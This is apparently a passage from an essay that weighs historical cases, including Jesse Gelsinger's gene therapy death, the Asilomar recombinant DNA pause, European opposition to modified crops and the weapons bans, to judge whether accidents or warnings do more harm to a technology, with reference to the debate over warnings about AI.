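Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and diet. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

American regulators found that the team had treated him even though his ammonia levels exceeded the trial's own limit, and had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. James Wilson, who led the institute running the trial, also held shares in a company with an interest in the research. In January 2000 the regulators halted the institute's trials. Russell has this sort of case in mind, because investigators could name the precautions the team had neglected.

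The wider field shrank, but not by much. Researchers worldwide began nearly 120 gene therapy trials in 1999 and about 85 in 2003, according to the Journal of Gene Medicine's register, and the number had recovered by 2006. Another accident followed Gelsinger's death during this period. In 2002, doctors in Paris reported leukaemia in children whose immune systems they had repaired with gene therapy, and regulators suspended similar trials.

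The effect on funding is much harder to measure. Biotechnology shares crashed in 2000 along with other technology shares, so investors had reason to leave whatever they thought of the trial. Many were probably also disappointed in gene therapy. In 1995 an expert panel had told the National Institutes of Health that researchers were overselling their results, and by 1999 very few patients had clearly benefited. The drop in trials is reasonable evidence that accidents hurt the field for a few years, but nobody has cleanly separated their effect from that of the crash and the disappointment.

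Safety research later helped the field recover. Wilson's laboratory turned to finding safer viruses, and one of them carries the gene in Zolgensma, which American regulators approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle disease.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared they might create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria.

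About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. For the more dangerous experiments, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it funded.

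The warning did frighten politicians, as one would expect from Atkinson's account. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977. But Congress passed none of them, and the field grew rapidly. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and when it sold shares to the public in 1980, the price rose from $35 to $88 within an hour.

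In this case, leading scientists gave a warning, and a pause and new regulation followed, but there was no serious accident. This refutes the claim that warnings from inside a field must ruin it, but it is much weaker evidence that the warning helped. The danger turned out to be smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and the technique was so useful that investors might have paid for it anyway. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it.

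Berg's request was also unusually easy to satisfy. It named particular experiments, most of the people who could do them knew one another, and the pause ended within a year with rules that let the work continue. The 2023 letter on AI called for a pause of similar length, but it asked competing companies to stop training their main products, and they did not.

### Modified crops in Europe

European opposition to genetically modified crops is the best case for the view that fear alone can hold back a technology. In 1996 British supermarkets began selling purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. By the end of 1999 the shops had withdrawn it, although nobody had shown that it harmed anyone.

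Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. The number of field trials fell by roughly three-quarters from 1998 to 2001, according to the European Commission. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing modified crops solely for European farmers. It said most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology.

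Meanwhile the crops spread elsewhere, and by 2019 farmers were growing them on about 190 million hectares, of which only about 110,000, or 0.06 per cent, were in the European Union. In 2016 the American National Academies found no good evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The fears about eating them therefore exceeded the evidence, and Europe lost research because of the opposition. Atkinson described a similar sequence for AI, but he named no company that, like BASF, had moved its research and said why.

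But Europeans had just been through a real food disaster. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from infected cattle. Shoppers then had good reason to doubt similar assurances about genetically modified crops. Americans had no such crisis, and they ate the same crops with much less protest.

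The first genetically modified crops mostly saved farmers work and pesticide, so shoppers gained little by accepting them. European farmers who disliked American competition also had a reason to support restrictions. No accident with the crops caused the restrictions, but the case does not show how much they were due to fear rather than to economic interest or mistrust left over from the beef crisis. People may also be slower to reject a technology they find useful every day, as many now find AI.

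### Biology and chemistry after the weapons bans

Russell and Tegmark gave no figures for their claim that biology and chemistry flourished after the weapons bans, but the figures support it at least for American biology. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty banning them came into force in 1975. The budget of the National Institutes of Health rose from about $1.1 billion in 1970 to $3.4 billion in 1980, an increase of around half after inflation. The government also turned part of Fort Detrick, its main germ warfare site, into a cancer research centre.

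The chemical weapons treaty, in force since 1997, did not noticeably hurt chemistry either. But these bans are an easy test, because very little of either field's income came from weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and most people did not learn the real cause until the 1990s, so the accident had little chance to change public opinion or budgets. It did no obvious harm to biology as a field. Whether an accident sets a field back depends partly on whether people hear of it and blame the technology.

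### Which cases people choose

Chernobyl and Jesse Gelsinger's death suggest that accidents hold technologies back, genetically modified crops in Europe suggest that fear does, and Asilomar suggests that warnings are harmless. These cases are not a random sample of the history of technology. People remember them because something dramatic happened, and each camp repeats the ones that support its view.

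A fairer list would include famous accidents that did a technology little lasting harm. The British-built Comet was the first jet airliner, and its maker had to withdraw it after two broke up in flight in early 1954. Passengers did not give up on jets. Boeing had a successful one in service by 1958, and the British industry never regained its lead. Nuclear power followed a somewhat similar course after Chernobyl, with most new construction eventually moving to China and Russia. An accident may do more lasting damage to the companies and countries that lead a technology than to the technology itself.

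The list should also include warnings that prevented accidents, but these are almost impossible to identify. The record would look the same whether the precautions agreed at Asilomar stopped an outbreak or there was never any danger. Past cases therefore tend to understate what good warnings achieve, while people can wrongly credit useless warnings when nothing goes wrong.

The answer can depend on how an event is classified. Russell counts Three Mile Island as an accident that damaged nuclear power. Someone on Atkinson's side could count it as a panic, because the radiation hurt nobody and any damage to the industry came from how people reacted. Both descriptions are accurate. The German closures after Fukushima raise the same problem, since an accident in Japan led Germany to shut reactors that had not failed.

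With these reservations, the cases suggest that a serious, well-publicised accident usually harms a field more than a warning does. The Swedish votes and the halted gene therapy trials followed soon after particular events. Warnings did most damage where a recent disaster had made people ready to believe them, as the British beef crisis did, and as Chernobyl did for the warnings of coal and oil lobbyists. Rising costs or disappointing results had often weakened a field before any accident.

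Warnings could still do more harm overall than accidents, because they are far more common. Suppose a technology attracts 100 prominent warnings, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious setback, and has two major accidents, each with a 50 per cent chance. Each accident is 25 times as likely as each warning to cause a setback, yet on average the warnings cause two setbacks and the accidents only one. If heeding the warnings prevented two further accidents, however, that would avert one setback on average, and the net harm from warnings would equal the harm from accidents. These numbers are invented, and nobody has collected the real ones for any of these technologies.
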